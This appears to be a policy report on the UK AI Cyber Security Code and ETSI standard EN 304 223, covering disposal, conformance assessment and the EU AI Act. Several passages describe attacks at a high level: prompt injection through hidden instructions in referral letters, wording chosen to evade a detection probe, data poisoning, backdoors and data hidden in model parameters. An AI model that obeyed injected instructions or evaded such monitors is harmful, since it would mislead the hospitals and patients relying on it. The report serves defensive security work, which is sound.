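Provision 12.3 recommends monitoring an AI system's "internal states" where this could help with security. DSIT does not define the term. Sotiropoulos gives three examples: a model's hidden layers, its attention weights (which show how strongly it connects different parts of the input) and the importance of each feature. If a customer's location suddenly became much less important to a fraud detector's results, for example, fraudsters might have started to disguise where they were, or someone might have tampered with the model.

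With a language model in 2026, the most useful internal states are probably its activations, the temporary numbers it calculates while processing a text. The software firm could record them for a thousand clean letters and a thousand with hidden instructions, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe would check each new letter as the assistant reads it. The firm would need to test or retrain the probe after every model update, because the same activations might no longer mean the same thing.

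False alarms limit the probe's usefulness. Suppose 20 of the month's 20,000 letters are malicious, and the probe detects 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. Staff would receive 18 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. That could be manageable if an alert only sent the letter to a nurse, but an alert would be a poor reason to block a referral. An attacker could also look for wording that the probe misses.

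A company that uses a model through an API usually cannot see the model's activations. Sotiropoulos accepts "no action" from a chatbot operator when another party runs the model, so provision 12.3 will change nothing for many System Operators. They can still monitor inputs, outputs and requests to other systems.

### What does "securely dispose" mean?

Under Provision 13.1, an organisation that transfers or shares ownership of a model or its training data has to involve Data Custodians and "securely dispose of these assets". The software firm could read this instruction in at least four ways if it sold the triage assistant to a competitor.

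| Reading | What the firm would do | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the assets | Delete the model and data | Nothing is left to transfer |
| Hand them over securely | Encrypt the files and confirm who receives them, since "disposal" can also mean a sale | The firm can keep a full copy |
| Delete what remains | Erase its own copies after the transfer | Joint owners may both need a copy |
| Clean them first | Remove passwords, settings and data that the buyer should not have | The text refers to the assets themselves, not their unwanted parts |

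The provision's next sentence should clarify the meaning, but it is garbled in the Code, where disposal "will protect AI security issues" that may pass between systems. ETSI changed this to protecting AI *against* such issues but kept "securely dispose". The corrected purpose fits the fourth reading best, although tidying would not remove a backdoor from the weights, and deleting the seller's copy would not protect the buyer from one either.

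In its guide, ETSI calls for procedures for "securely transferring or deleting" data and models, with Data Custodians approving each action. A firm could reasonably combine the last three readings by removing what the buyer should not receive, transferring the rest securely, and deleting any copies it has no right or need to keep. The contract should list any copies the firm keeps.

A laboratory that publishes a model's weights normally licenses them and keeps ownership, so provision 13.1 probably does not apply to an open release.

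### Retiring a system

Provision 13.2 requires an organisation that decommissions a model or system to involve Data Custodians and "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". The provision does not mention the model's weights, but Sotiropoulos includes them in his fraud-detection example. The NCSC explains that a model represents the data it learned from, so an attacker may be able to recover information from the weights after the original files have been deleted.

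Deleting everything could also destroy evidence the hospital needs later. If a patient claimed two years later that the assistant had wrongly delayed their treatment, the hospital would need the logs and perhaps the model itself. The NCSC advises organisations to consider how long they may have to explain or defend past decisions. The Australian government's *Statement 41* tells agencies to keep compliance records when they wipe the servers. But ETSI's guide says that nobody should be able to restore a retired system, which is hard to guarantee if the weights and settings are in an archive. The word "applicable" in 13.2 allows for an archive. The hospital could keep an encrypted one, separate from its live systems, and destroy the key on a fixed date. Destroying the key would also make any backups encrypted with it unreadable.

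### Copies that deletion cannot reach

If the laboratory that made the assistant's underlying model retires it and deletes its own files, the software firm's fine-tuned version and every other downloaded copy will still work. The laboratory can take down its download page and warn users, but it cannot recall the weights. Deletion still protects anything the laboratory never released, such as private training data and intermediate versions of the model. Sotiropoulos tells open-access developers to erase both.

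But the laboratory should keep its record of where the training data came from, because users of the surviving copies would still need it to trace a poisoning attack. Provision 13.2 does not distinguish between these records and the data.

The Code also does not require a Developer to announce that it is retiring a model. Sotiropoulos recommends notifying customers of a hosted service, but a hospital with a downloaded copy might not learn that security updates had stopped. UK law already requires makers of connected devices to publish a minimum support period with an end date. A similar rule for models would be easy to check, and it would help System Operators more than deleting a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

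### Models that retain deleted data

Deleting a patient's record from the fine-tuning data, like deleting poisoned documents, does not change a model already trained on it. The software firm could retrain the assistant without the record, starting from the laboratory's original model, but retraining that original model would cost the laboratory far more. "Unlearning" methods, which adjust the existing weights, are meant to remove the influence of particular data at lower cost. It is difficult to prove that no trace remains, because even if a model no longer repeats a record, it may still be possible to tell that the model was trained on it.

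ETSI acknowledges in its guide that a system containing personal data may need to allow partial deletion and a model update on request. The Code doesn't provide for this, and 13.2 applies only when a whole model or system is retired. *Decommissioning military AI systems* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls decommissioning a less-investigated part of the AI lifecycle and announces a project to inform technical standards for it.

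A firm has more control before training begins. It can leave out details the assistant does not need, such as names and addresses, or use differential privacy, a statistical method that limits how much any one person's record can affect the model. Either step can make the assistant less accurate, particularly for rare conditions, so the firm would have to test how many urgent cases the assistant then misses.

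## From UK code to European standard, 2025

DSIT published the Code on 31 January 2025, with two ETSI documents already planned. The UK government's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), the web page that introduces the Code, lists them as TS 104 223 for the requirements and TR 104 128 for the implementation guide. DSIT's text went to ETSI's Technical Committee on Securing Artificial Intelligence (TC SAI), whose members include government bodies and cyber security experts.

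According to ETSI, the committee completed TS 104 223 on 15 April, 74 days after the Code came out. The committee was adapting a text on which DSIT had already consulted, so it did not have to write the 72 provisions from scratch. ETSI (2025) announced the specification on 23 April. The European Standard took longer because national standards organisations had to approve it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
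| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the Code |
| 15 April 2025 | TC SAI completes TS 104 223 |
| 8 September 2025 | National standards organisations start consulting and voting on a draft European Standard |
| 8 December 2025 | Voting closes, and ETSI adopts EN 304 223 |
| 14 January 2026 | ETSI announces the standard |
| 31 March 2026 | Deadline for national organisations to announce it |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for them to make it a national standard and withdraw conflicting ones |

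### The national vote

ETSI's *NSOs Guide* (2023) explains the procedure to national standards organisations. Over 90 days, each organisation consults people in its own country, sends their comments to ETSI and casts a vote. Each country has one vote, and some votes carry more weight than others. According to ETSI's list of stages, if an organisation proposes a technical change, the committee has to meet and discuss it. The text can then go to a second, 60-day vote.

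ETSI adopted EN 304 223 on the day the first vote closed, so there was no second vote and no time for a committee meeting. This suggests that no country insisted on a technical change. The introduction, scope, references and definitions are the same in ETSI's September draft and the final version.

ETSI said in its announcement that national organisations had extensively reviewed and formally approved the standard, and that this strengthened its authority. The approval did add authority, but the review seems to have changed little or nothing in the text. ETSI did not publish the vote count with the announcement. Scott Cadzow, who chairs TC SAI, told ETSI (2026) that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are resilient and secure by design. The standard offers no such assurance, because provision 3.4 keeps the warning that extra risk will remain.

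### What the deadlines oblige anyone to do

A European Standard places duties on national standards organisations that a technical specification does not. While ETSI prepares the standard, these organisations normally observe a "standstill" and do not work on national standards that could interfere with it. Once ETSI has published the standard, they have to adopt it.

Each organisation had until 31 March 2026 to announce that EN 304 223 existed. By 30 September it had to publish the identical text, in translation if it wished, or endorse the standard in a notice with details of where to find it. Either step makes EN 304 223 a national standard. The organisation also had until 30 September to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

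Some countries acted early. Estonia's edition of the ETSI standard has been valid since 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published its edition a week later. Serbia, which is not in the EU, published the ETSI text on 31 March 2026.

These deadlines do not apply to companies. A Slovenian software firm that was not following EN 304 223 on 1 October 2026 broke no rule. The standard may still affect the firm when it bids for work. A Slovenian hospital can now write a national standard on AI security into its contracts, and there should be no conflicting Slovenian standard for the firm to cite instead.

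### What changed in the text

EN 304 223 contains all 72 provisions of the Code in the same order, and no "shall" became a "should" or vice versa. Most of the edits, such as replacing "your AI system" with "the AI system", only make the text suitable for a standard. The larger changes are mainly in the definitions and introductory material.

| Subject | Code, January 2025 | EN 304 223, December 2025 |
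|---|---|---|
| What counts as AI | Systems for tasks that typically require human intelligence | Engineered systems that generate outputs for objectives set by people |
| System Operator | Embeds or deploys AI | Also covers ongoing maintenance |
| End-user | Employees and UK consumers | Employees and consumers anywhere |
| Legal roles | Refers readers to UK data protection guidance | Mentions data protection roles in general and links two of the Code's roles to the EU AI Act |
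| Life of a system | Five phases | The same phases, matched to stages in the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 |
| Related UK codes | Read the Code with DSIT's software and governance codes | No mention of either |
| Typical organisations | A table showing which roles they are likely to hold | No table |
| Testing before deployment, in the introduction to principle 10 | Organisations "should" consider it | A note says it "is to be considered" |
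| Protecting and checking data (5.4 and 5.4.1) | No cross-references | Two cross-references, apparently the wrong way round |
| Transfer of models (13.1) | Garbled explanation of the purpose | Corrected explanation |
| Glossary | 15 terms, including "explainability" and "inference attack" | 19 terms, without those two |
| Checking compliance | No method | Refers to TS 104 216 for a method |

ETSI's new definition of an AI system is broader than it first appears. It could include a fixed formula that a bank employee writes to approve or reject loans, because the formula generates decisions for an objective that people have set. Few people would say that such a formula needs human intelligence, and it would probably fall outside the AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. A company using both documents should therefore not assume that they cover the same products.

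Dropping the reference to the software code is a loss, because DSIT wrote the AI Code as an addendum to it. ETSI kept the provisions that rely on the software code but does not tell readers where to find the remaining requirements. A company in Poland or Japan that starts from EN 304 223 therefore has to choose its own standard for ordinary software.

The mapping to ISO/IEC 22989 places DSIT's design and development phases in a single ISO stage, "Design and development", and each of the other three phases in a stage of its own. It adds no duties and mainly helps companies that already organise their paperwork around the ISO standard.

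ETSI also left a reference to the UK Code in EN 304 223. According to the standard's definition of End-users, the group exists because "the voluntary Code" has placed expectations on the other roles. The standard never identifies this code, and its 25 references include the NCSC's 2023 guidelines but not the UK Code. Readers have to learn about the connection elsewhere, for example from techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, which names the guidelines and the UK Code as the two documents behind the standard.

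#### References that companies no longer have to apply

The most important correction between the specification and the standard concerned references to other documents. In the specification, TS 104 223, ETSI listed 21 outside documents as "normative", meaning that a reader needs them to apply it. They included both a draft and the final version of the risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and a beta version of OpenAI's framework for its own models. Under a literal reading, a small company fine-tuning a chatbot would have had to work through all 21.

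ETSI probably did not intend this, because elsewhere in the specification it described the documents as signposts to related work. In EN 304 223, ETSI moved all 21 to the "informative" list, whose contents are not required for conformance, so a company now has to meet only the provisions themselves.

#### Two numbering systems

ETSI renumbered the provisions, so provision 2.6 of the Code, on permissions, is provision 5.1.2-6 in the standard. Some numbers appear in both documents with different meanings. In the Code, 5.4.2 is the provision on protecting confidential model weights, but in EN 304 223, clause 5.4.2 contains all of principle 12, on monitoring. A contract that requires a supplier to "comply with 5.4.2" therefore needs to name the document as well.

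### Why EN 304 223 is not a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard supplies the technical detail behind an EU law. The European Commission requests it from one or more of the three recognised European standards bodies, and can then cite the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence that it does not.

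EN 304 223 gives no such presumption. ETSI approved it under a procedure reserved for standards that are not harmonised, and the Estonian catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation beside it. ETSI's rules let national organisations outside the European Economic Area, including the British Standards Institution, vote on ordinary standards but not on harmonised ones, so the UK would have had no vote on a harmonised version of its own Code.

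The AI Act's main requirement on cyber security is Article 15. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cyber security throughout a system's life. Its fifth paragraph deals with outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour or results. Where appropriate, the system needs measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks of several kinds:

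- poisoning of training data
- poisoning of pre-trained components
- inputs designed to make the model fail
- attacks on confidentiality, such as extracting training data
- exploitation of flaws in the model

Article 15 does not specify how much protection is "appropriate". A company that sells the triage assistant to an Irish hospital would need to know this, since the Act classifies emergency triage systems as high-risk.

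### The standard that is meant to support Article 15

The Commission asked the other two recognised bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to provide the detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, wrote prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, and released it for public comment in May 2026. The "pr" marks it as a draft.

| | EN 304 223 | prEN 18282 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Published | Draft |
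| Main subject | AI systems in general, except those that academics build only for research | High-risk AI systems under the AI Act |
| Arrangement | By phase in the life of a system | Mostly by type of attack |
| Ordinary cyber security | Partly covered | Left to other standards |
| Red teaming | Not mentioned | Has its own heading under testing |
| How to judge whether a measure is good enough | Not explained | Objective criteria promised in the scope |
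| Link to the AI Act | Compares roles | An annex relates the standard to the Act's requirements |
| Length | 16 pages | About 55 pages |

Provision 2.2 of the Code does not explain how to tell whether a system can withstand attacks. The JTC 21 draft comes closer to doing so. It sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each main type of attack, and includes a clause on acceptance criteria for tests. It also defines indirect prompt injection, which the ETSI standard mentions only in its introduction.

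JTC 21 accepts that nobody can remove every risk. It lets providers replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify the choice in their technical documentation. The effect will depend largely on how strictly authorities judge those justifications.

The enquiry on the draft closed in July 2026. ISS's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the Serbian standards body's entry for the draft, dates the enquiry from 7 May to 6 July. DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) lists 15 July as the deadline for comments from people in Germany. Neither entry shows a later stage.

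The next step may be quicker than usual because AI standards can temporarily skip the formal vote if the enquiry has a positive result, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If prEN 18282 takes this route, JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that people had already reported. The standard would give companies a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal.

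Meanwhile, a company can use EN 304 223 to organise its work and collect evidence. The triage firm's threat model, test reports and training data records would help it show that it had taken Article 15 seriously. But the firm would still have to argue from that evidence that its system met the law, because a certificate of compliance with EN 304 223 would not be enough to prove it.

### ETSI's comparison with the AI Act

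In May 2025, a month after TC SAI completed the specification, ETSI (2025) published TR 104 065, which compares its own work with the Act and looks for gaps. In it, ETSI acknowledges that a standards body cannot publish a harmonised standard on its own initiative. ETSI had started no work to answer the Commission's request, but it has an agreement with JTC 21 that lets each side send experts to the other's meetings. JTC 21 can also cite ETSI's documents.

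The report matches each principle in TS 104 223 to articles of the Act. Rearranged by article, the main matches are as follows.

| Article of the AI Act | Subject | Principles that ETSI matches to it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | AI literacy | 1 |
| 9 | Risk management | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13 |
| 10 | Data and data governance | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 13 |
| 14 | Human oversight | 4, 8, 10, 12 |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cyber security | 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12, 13 |
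| 50 | Transparency | 10 |
| 72 | Monitoring after a product goes on sale | 10, 11, 12 |

The table is useful as an index, but a match shows only that two texts cover the same subject. For example, Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. A company that let a high-risk system act without any human check would breach Article 14 but could still satisfy principle 4.

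Article 10's quality criteria for training data also go beyond the Code's scope, because they include checking for bias. A recruitment firm could therefore document and protect its data exactly as principles 5 to 9 require and still fail to comply with Article 10.

ETSI itself warns that conforming to one of its specifications does not give complete assurance of meeting the matching article. Its report is not entirely consistent about Article 15. In one part, ETSI suggests that TC SAI's documents may meet the article. In the article-by-article list, however, it describes ways of measuring accuracy, robustness and cyber security as a topic "gaining interest", and cites a specification on explaining AI decisions instead of TS 104 223. The company would be unwise to rely on the more optimistic passage.

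ETSI also suggests using TS 104 223 under Article 95, which encourages voluntary codes of conduct. This use fits the text better, because DSIT wrote it as a voluntary baseline for all kinds of systems, including the many that the Act does not class as high-risk.

### Has the UK updated its Code?

DSIT promised in the Code to update it and its implementation guide to match ETSI's versions. It had not done so by 19 May 2026, more than five months after ETSI adopted the European Standard. The UK government's page still showed 31 January 2025 as its only date, described the submission to ETSI as a future step and did not mention EN 304 223. Since the decision in July 2026 to break up DSIT, it has been unclear who will make the update.

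The delay matters little for most companies, since an organisation that meets the Code's 72 provisions has also done nearly everything in the standard. The main exception is contractors that only maintain AI systems, because ETSI counts them as System Operators and DSIT does not. If the government copied ETSI's text in full, British readers would also lose the table of typical organisations and the instruction to also use the software code. The government could avoid this by correcting the faulty wording and adding a list of the differences.

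The differences between the two texts could grow if ETSI revises the standard, for example to add provisions on AI agents. A company that followed the Code would then be working to older requirements than its customers abroad, and would find no notice of this on the government's page.

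## How organisations apply the standard and how compliance is checked

A company that wants to follow EN 304 223 can find plenty of advice on what to do, but much less on how to prove that it has done enough.

### The implementation guide

John Sotiropoulos, a senior security architect at Kainos, wrote the guide for DSIT. He also co-leads the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of security risks in products built on large language models (LLMs), published by the non-profit OWASP. The UK government says DSIT and NCSC officials reviewed each version of the guide, and the NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* says the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also provided technical reviews. DSIT published the guide with the Code, and ETSI issued it as TR 104 128 in May 2025.

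ETSI's version of the implementation guide is 74 pages long, compared with 16 for the standard. Each provision has an entry that gives its text, the threats it addresses, suggested measures and further reading. Each measure includes advice for four example organisations.

| Example | What the organisation does | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app | Builds a chatbot on another company's model, which it reaches through an API | A large enterprise, a small shop, a hospital, a local council |
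| Fraud detection | Trains an open-access model further and hosts the result | A mid-sized software company |
| LLM provider | Develops a model for text, audio and images, and sells access to it | A technology company |
| Open-access LLM | Develops or uses an open-access model | A small organisation releasing a model for contract work, a law firm, a rural development organisation |

The advice differs most where the organisations control different things. In an emergency, the chatbot's operator can switch to another supplier's model or to pre-written replies. The fraud-detection company can return to an earlier version of its own model. The open-access developer stops accepting outside contributions, checks its datasets and restores a saved version.

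ETSI's suggestions also depend on the organisation's size. It suggests that the chatbot's operator fix critical flaws within 48 hours, moderate ones within 14 days and minor ones within 30 days, but lets the open-access team agree its own deadlines. It also treats formal supply chain frameworks as not applicable to small organisations. Elsewhere the examples add little. For training tailored to people's jobs, for instance, three of the four entries only refer readers to the chatbot example.

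The open-access category is the least satisfactory because it groups organisations that release a model with others that only use one. The whole category is exempt from rate limits, although a rural organisation that hosts a public advice service for farmers can limit queries and probably should.

ETSI also kept much of the guide's UK-specific content. More than 20 of its 151 references are to material from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, which is of limited use to a company in Poland.

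None of the advice is binding. ETSI allows organisations to meet the provisions in other ways, so an assessor could not fail a company just for ignoring the guide. The advice could still help an assessor design a test plan, as ETSI suggests.

### One provision, from text to records

Provision 2.4 of the Code (5.1.2-4 in the standard) requires any Developer or System Operator that uses an external component to carry out a risk assessment and due diligence that cover AI-specific risks, "in line with their existing software development processes". ETSI counts software libraries, models and datasets as components. It advises organisations to assess each one before using it, accept only approved sources, and record the source, version and licence.

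The table below shows how two of the example organisations would apply the provision. ETSI does not list the records in the last row, but an organisation that followed its advice would normally produce them.

| | Hospital with a health-advice chatbot | Fraud-detection company |
|---|---|---|
| Main external components | A language model behind an API, software packages | A downloaded model, software packages |
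| ETSI's advice | Read the documentation, scan the packages for known flaws, and consult published benchmarks or test the model | Do the same, scan the model file for hidden code, keep approved models in an internal repository, and set alerts for security notices |
| Records to inspect | A dated risk assessment, scan reports, the benchmarks or test results, and a data protection impact assessment if the chatbot handles personal data | Similar records, plus the model scan, the list of approved files with their hashes, and notes on how staff handled alerts |

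An assessor could check some of this quickly. If the fraud-detection company's model went live on 2 June and its risk assessment is dated 10 June, the company did not follow ETSI's advice to assess the model first. The assessor could also calculate the hash of the model in use and check that it is on the list of approved files. The hospital never receives its model's file, so the assessor would instead compare the version named in the risk assessment with the version the chatbot's software requests.

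The quality of the assessment is harder to judge. A one-page form that rates prompt injection as "low risk" may carry the right date and still be wrong. A company with careless software processes could also argue that careless due diligence was in line with them. The standard does not settle this point, but the better reading is that the phrase specifies where the work fits into a company's procedures and does not excuse shallow work.

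### Who can do the checking

Conformance assessment means checking, by a stated method, whether a product or organisation meets a standard. In a first-party assessment, the organisation checks itself. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks its supplier or pays someone to do so. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of both. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the product or organisation has passed.

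| Kind | Available for EN 304 223? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First-party | Yes, any organisation can work through the provisions | The organisation wants a good result |
| Second-party | Yes, if the contract gives the customer access to the evidence | The customer may lack the skill or bargaining power |
| Third-party | Possible as a private service | Each assessor may use a different method |
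| Certification | No known scheme | Companies have no recognised certificate to show buyers |

The nearest commercial schemes cover other subjects. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched AI assurance schemes for high-risk biometrics, language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A buyer could not tell from a certificate that a model performs well whether its developer had met the standard's provisions on, for example, access controls or disposal.

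Official bodies want more independent checking. The AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative that helps organisations use AI standards, lists conformity assessment among the measures that could spread adoption. When DSIT published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, the government was still exploring ways to support a high-quality market for such assessment.

For now, a hospital buying the triage assistant should rely mainly on its own checks. Any supplier can claim to comply with EN 304 223, so the hospital should ask for evidence. A useful self-declaration would name the product version and the edition of the standard, and explain why the supplier treated each excluded provision as not applicable.

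### The missing method

EN 304 223 refers readers to another ETSI document, TS 104 216, for an assessment method. In January 2026, techUK described TS 104 216 as a conformity assessment still in development. It is unclear whether ETSI has since published it, and it is not known what the method is or what evidence would be acceptable.

ETSI has written a test specification for consumer devices, but designing a method for AI would involve more decisions. Some provisions, such as those on staff training, apply to an organisation, while others apply to a single product or model. If a developer sells 12 products, an assessor might need to check its staff training once but test each product's resistance to attack separately. A certificate would have to state which of these checks it covered.

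A method would also need a rule for the 23 provisions that contain only recommendations. In its guide, ETSI expects organisations to follow recommendations unless they are not appropriate, for example because of the type of model. An assessor following the guide would ask for a reason each time a company skipped a recommendation, while one who checked only the requirements would not, so the same company could fail one assessment and pass the other.

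### Judging "proportionate" and "appropriate"

Some vague words in the standard are fairly easy to define precisely. System Operators have to share certain documents with End-users in an "accessible" way, and ETSI's guide gives the example of a document that meets version 2.1 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines. Those guidelines contain detailed criteria that an assessor can test.

Provision 5.4.2 uses the word "proportionate" for the protection of confidential model weights, but gives no comparable way to measure it. Suppose a fraud-detection company lets 20 engineers copy its weights and logs each copy. An assessor used to banks might find 20 far too many, while one used to small software firms might be impressed that there was a log at all, and both could defend their conclusions from the text.

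The word "appropriate" causes a similar problem in provision 2.5, which covers matching a system's use to the sensitivity of its training data. Using the triage assistant to sort patients is clearly closer to the purpose of their records than using it to plan a marketing campaign. But reasonable people could disagree about whether it is appropriate to use it to predict which patients will miss appointments.

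No fixed limit would suit every organisation that the standard covers, so an assessor could instead judge the company's reasons for its security measures. The assessor would ask which attackers the company had considered, how much harm a theft would do, which stronger measures it had rejected and who had accepted the remaining risk. This approach keeps the standard flexible but favours companies that write well, so the assessor should also test some of the claims. For example, if the company states that only 20 named engineers can copy the model weights, the assessor can ask an engineer who is not on the list to try.

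### When the system keeps changing

Even a careful assessment goes out of date. *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (Zorz, 2026) explains that a certificate shows what was evaluated, in which version and configuration, but does not show that the product is secure today. This is a particular problem for AI systems, whose behaviour can change each time they are retrained.

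ETSI (2026) argued in January that auditing AI-enabled systems at a single point in time is no longer enough. Its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), or TS 104 008, describes how to automate most of the checking and repeat it throughout a system's life. ETSI's committee on testing methods produced the specification, with a large contribution from Fraunhofer FOKUS, the German research institute behind *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

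| | One-off audit | Continuous auditing under TS 104 008 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Auditors identify them for each audit | The organisation compiles them beforehand and turns them into measurements |
| Evidence | Auditors interview staff, observe work and read documents | Software collects logs, test results and other data |
| Findings | Auditors use their judgement | Software compares results with set thresholds |
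| Report | One at the end | A new status after each cycle |
| Follow-up | Auditors check later that the company fixed the problems | The next cycle of measurements shows whether the fix worked |

TS 104 008 covers quality, safety and other subjects as well as security. It does not mention EN 304 223, but it accepts requirements from any suitable standard, so a company could use the two together.

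#### Two worked examples

ETSI illustrates the method with a company's assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies. Its answers and logs must not contain readable personal data. Every week, and whenever the company deploys a new version, software scans samples of its outputs and the logs for names, email addresses and phone numbers. The system passes if the scan finds personal data in no more than 0.5% of them. The scan finds it in 0.3%, so the report records the system as conformant.

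The test is weaker than the requirement it measures. The rule allows no personal data, but if a scan covered 100,000 entries, 300 could contain some and the system would still pass. ETSI considers a limit of zero impractical because detection tools raise false alarms. That is fair, but the tools also miss personal data, so the true share could be above the 0.5% threshold. Buyers need to know the threshold as well as whether a system is "conformant".

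In the second example, a retailer uses a model to forecast demand. Each day, software scores how much current sales data differs from the training data. A score below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. The company sets its limit at 0.20. When the score stays above the limit for three days and reaches 0.27, the status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)" and the company has eight days to retrain the model. An annual audit could have missed the problem for months.

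#### Applying the method to EN 304 223

The software firm could use a similar check for hidden instructions in referral letters. Before each release of the triage assistant, it might run 200 malicious test letters and block the release if the assistant obeyed more than two. This would catch an update that made the assistant easier to manipulate. Passing the check would be weaker evidence that the assistant could withstand a new attack, because attackers would use other letters and the firm might train the model on the 200 test letters. People would still need to devise new attacks from time to time.

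Some provisions are easier to check automatically than others. Software can check every day that logging is switched on, that the model's hash matches the approved one and that nobody has widened the assistant's permissions. It cannot easily assess whether a warning to nurses is clear, or whether a Data Custodian took a real part in a discussion. A yearly review by a person would suit those provisions, with automated checks of the others in between.

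TS 104 008 also helps somewhat with interpreting "proportionate". Companies have to justify each pass mark by the system's intended use and circumstances, with reference to its risk classification, which gives an assessor a written argument to examine. But the company being audited leads the setting of the pass marks, and in a self-assessment it also collects the results and records its own status. An outside assessor who looked only at the results could miss a pass mark that was far too lenient, so the pass marks need independent review too.

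#### A certificate that updates itself

ETSI describes a "living certificate" as one possible use of the method. A certification body's software would read the evidence through a secure connection and could renew or withdraw the certificate automatically. The provider would be liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying its rules correctly.

ETSI also allows one company's assessment to draw on another's. The hospital's system could retrieve the current status of the software firm's assistant, which would depend partly on the status of the laboratory's model. If the laboratory's model failed a check, the hospital would find out without waiting for someone to warn it. For this to work, both suppliers would have to run such assessments and let customers' software read the results.

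All this would be expensive for a small company. ETSI's prerequisites include monitoring infrastructure, people who can turn legal and technical requirements into measurements, and an AI literacy programme for staff. Organisations that run their own copies of an open-access model would also have to set up their own checks, because the developer cannot monitor those copies.

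## ETSI's wider work on securing AI

EN 304 223 sets duties and mostly leaves each organisation to choose its methods. Some of those methods appear in other documents from TC SAI, the ETSI committee that adapted the Code. The committee produced 16 publications in its first 18 months, according to its chair (Cadzow, 2025, *A view from ETSI TC SAI*).

### From industry group to full committee

ETSI first worked on AI security through an Industry Specification Group (ISG). According to Digital Watch's *ETSI establishes specification group on securing AI*, the group covered protecting AI from attack, countering attacks that use AI, and using AI for defence. Its reports carried limited authority. For example, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform Security Framework* (2023) opens with a disclaimer that it represents the views of the members who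 took part, not necessarily those of ETSI's whole membership.

In December 2023 the members moved their work to a full technical committee, TC SAI, which held its first meeting on 4 December, elected Cadzow and adopted 11 work items (ETSI, 2023). According to ETSI's *Technical Committee (TC) Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI) Activity Report 2023*, the main new power was to contribute directly to the European Commission's requests for standards. A technical committee can also take a text through the national vote that makes it a European Standard, whereas an ISG publishes only its own group reports and specifications.

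A full committee's power to produce European Standards has mattered more for the Code than its power to answer Commission requests. Cadzow confirmed in May 2025 that the Commission had not invited ETSI to answer its request on the AI Act. But DSIT's text could not have become EN 304 223 by this route without a full committee.

ETSI's *TC SAI*, the committee's web page, now lists four areas of work. The societal one was not among the ISG's original three.

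| Area | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI | Attacks on AI systems | EN 304 223 |
| Countering attacks that use AI | Deepfakes, automated phishing, malicious code | TR 104 062, on manipulated images and voices |
| Using AI for defence | Models that help to detect attacks | The detection service in TS 104 033 |
| Societal safety and security | Responsible use and protection of people at risk | TR 104 159, on harm from generative AI |

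The Code deals almost entirely with the first area, so a company that wants ETSI's advice on deepfakes has to consult ETSI documents other than the baseline standard.

### Threats, defences and a shared vocabulary

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (TR 104 221, 2025) divides the life of a machine-learning system into nine stages, from acquiring data to updating the model. For most of them, ETSI considers what could compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It identifies risks to all three in training and deployment, but only the problems of ordinary software in designing the model and writing its code.

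ETSI also distinguishes poisoning attacks from backdoor attacks, which people often confuse. A poisoning attack needs action only during training, while a backdoor attack also needs someone to use the trigger later. In one of the less familiar attacks in the report, an attacker who knows something about a model's parameters can hide training data in the parameters' unused bits and so leak it inside the model file.

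The report updates one from 2020 and now looks dated. ETSI groups attacks under poisoning, input attack and evasion, backdoors, and reverse engineering, with no heading for prompt injection. A company that based its threat model on these headings alone could miss prompt injection, the main weakness of its AI assistant.

The companion volume on defences is ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Mitigation Strategy Report* (TR 104 222, 2024). It is a natural place to look for ways to meet provision 2.2, on withstanding attacks. But inclusion in the report is not evidence that a defence works, and the Belfast researchers' doubts about untested academic defences apply here too.

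Cadzow recalled that when the ISG began, people had no common understanding of what counted as an attack on AI. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), or TS 104 050, addresses this with an ontology of threats. An ontology sorts things into classes, as a taxonomy does, and also records how they relate. For example, a taxonomy might list poisoning and backdoors as two attacks on training, and an ontology could add that poisoning alters training data, which can create a backdoor that a trigger activates. Two companies that used the same terms and relationships could compare their threat models more easily.

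TS 104 224 covers explicability, meaning that a system can show its working, and transparency, meaning that people can examine the system. ETSI's 2023 activity report gives the example of a recruitment system designed to filter candidates by a personal characteristic. Someone who could examine the system's reasoning would find the filter. The specification could help with principle 4 of the Code, which recommends making outputs easy to assess but does not specify what a good explanation contains.

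### Harm from generative AI

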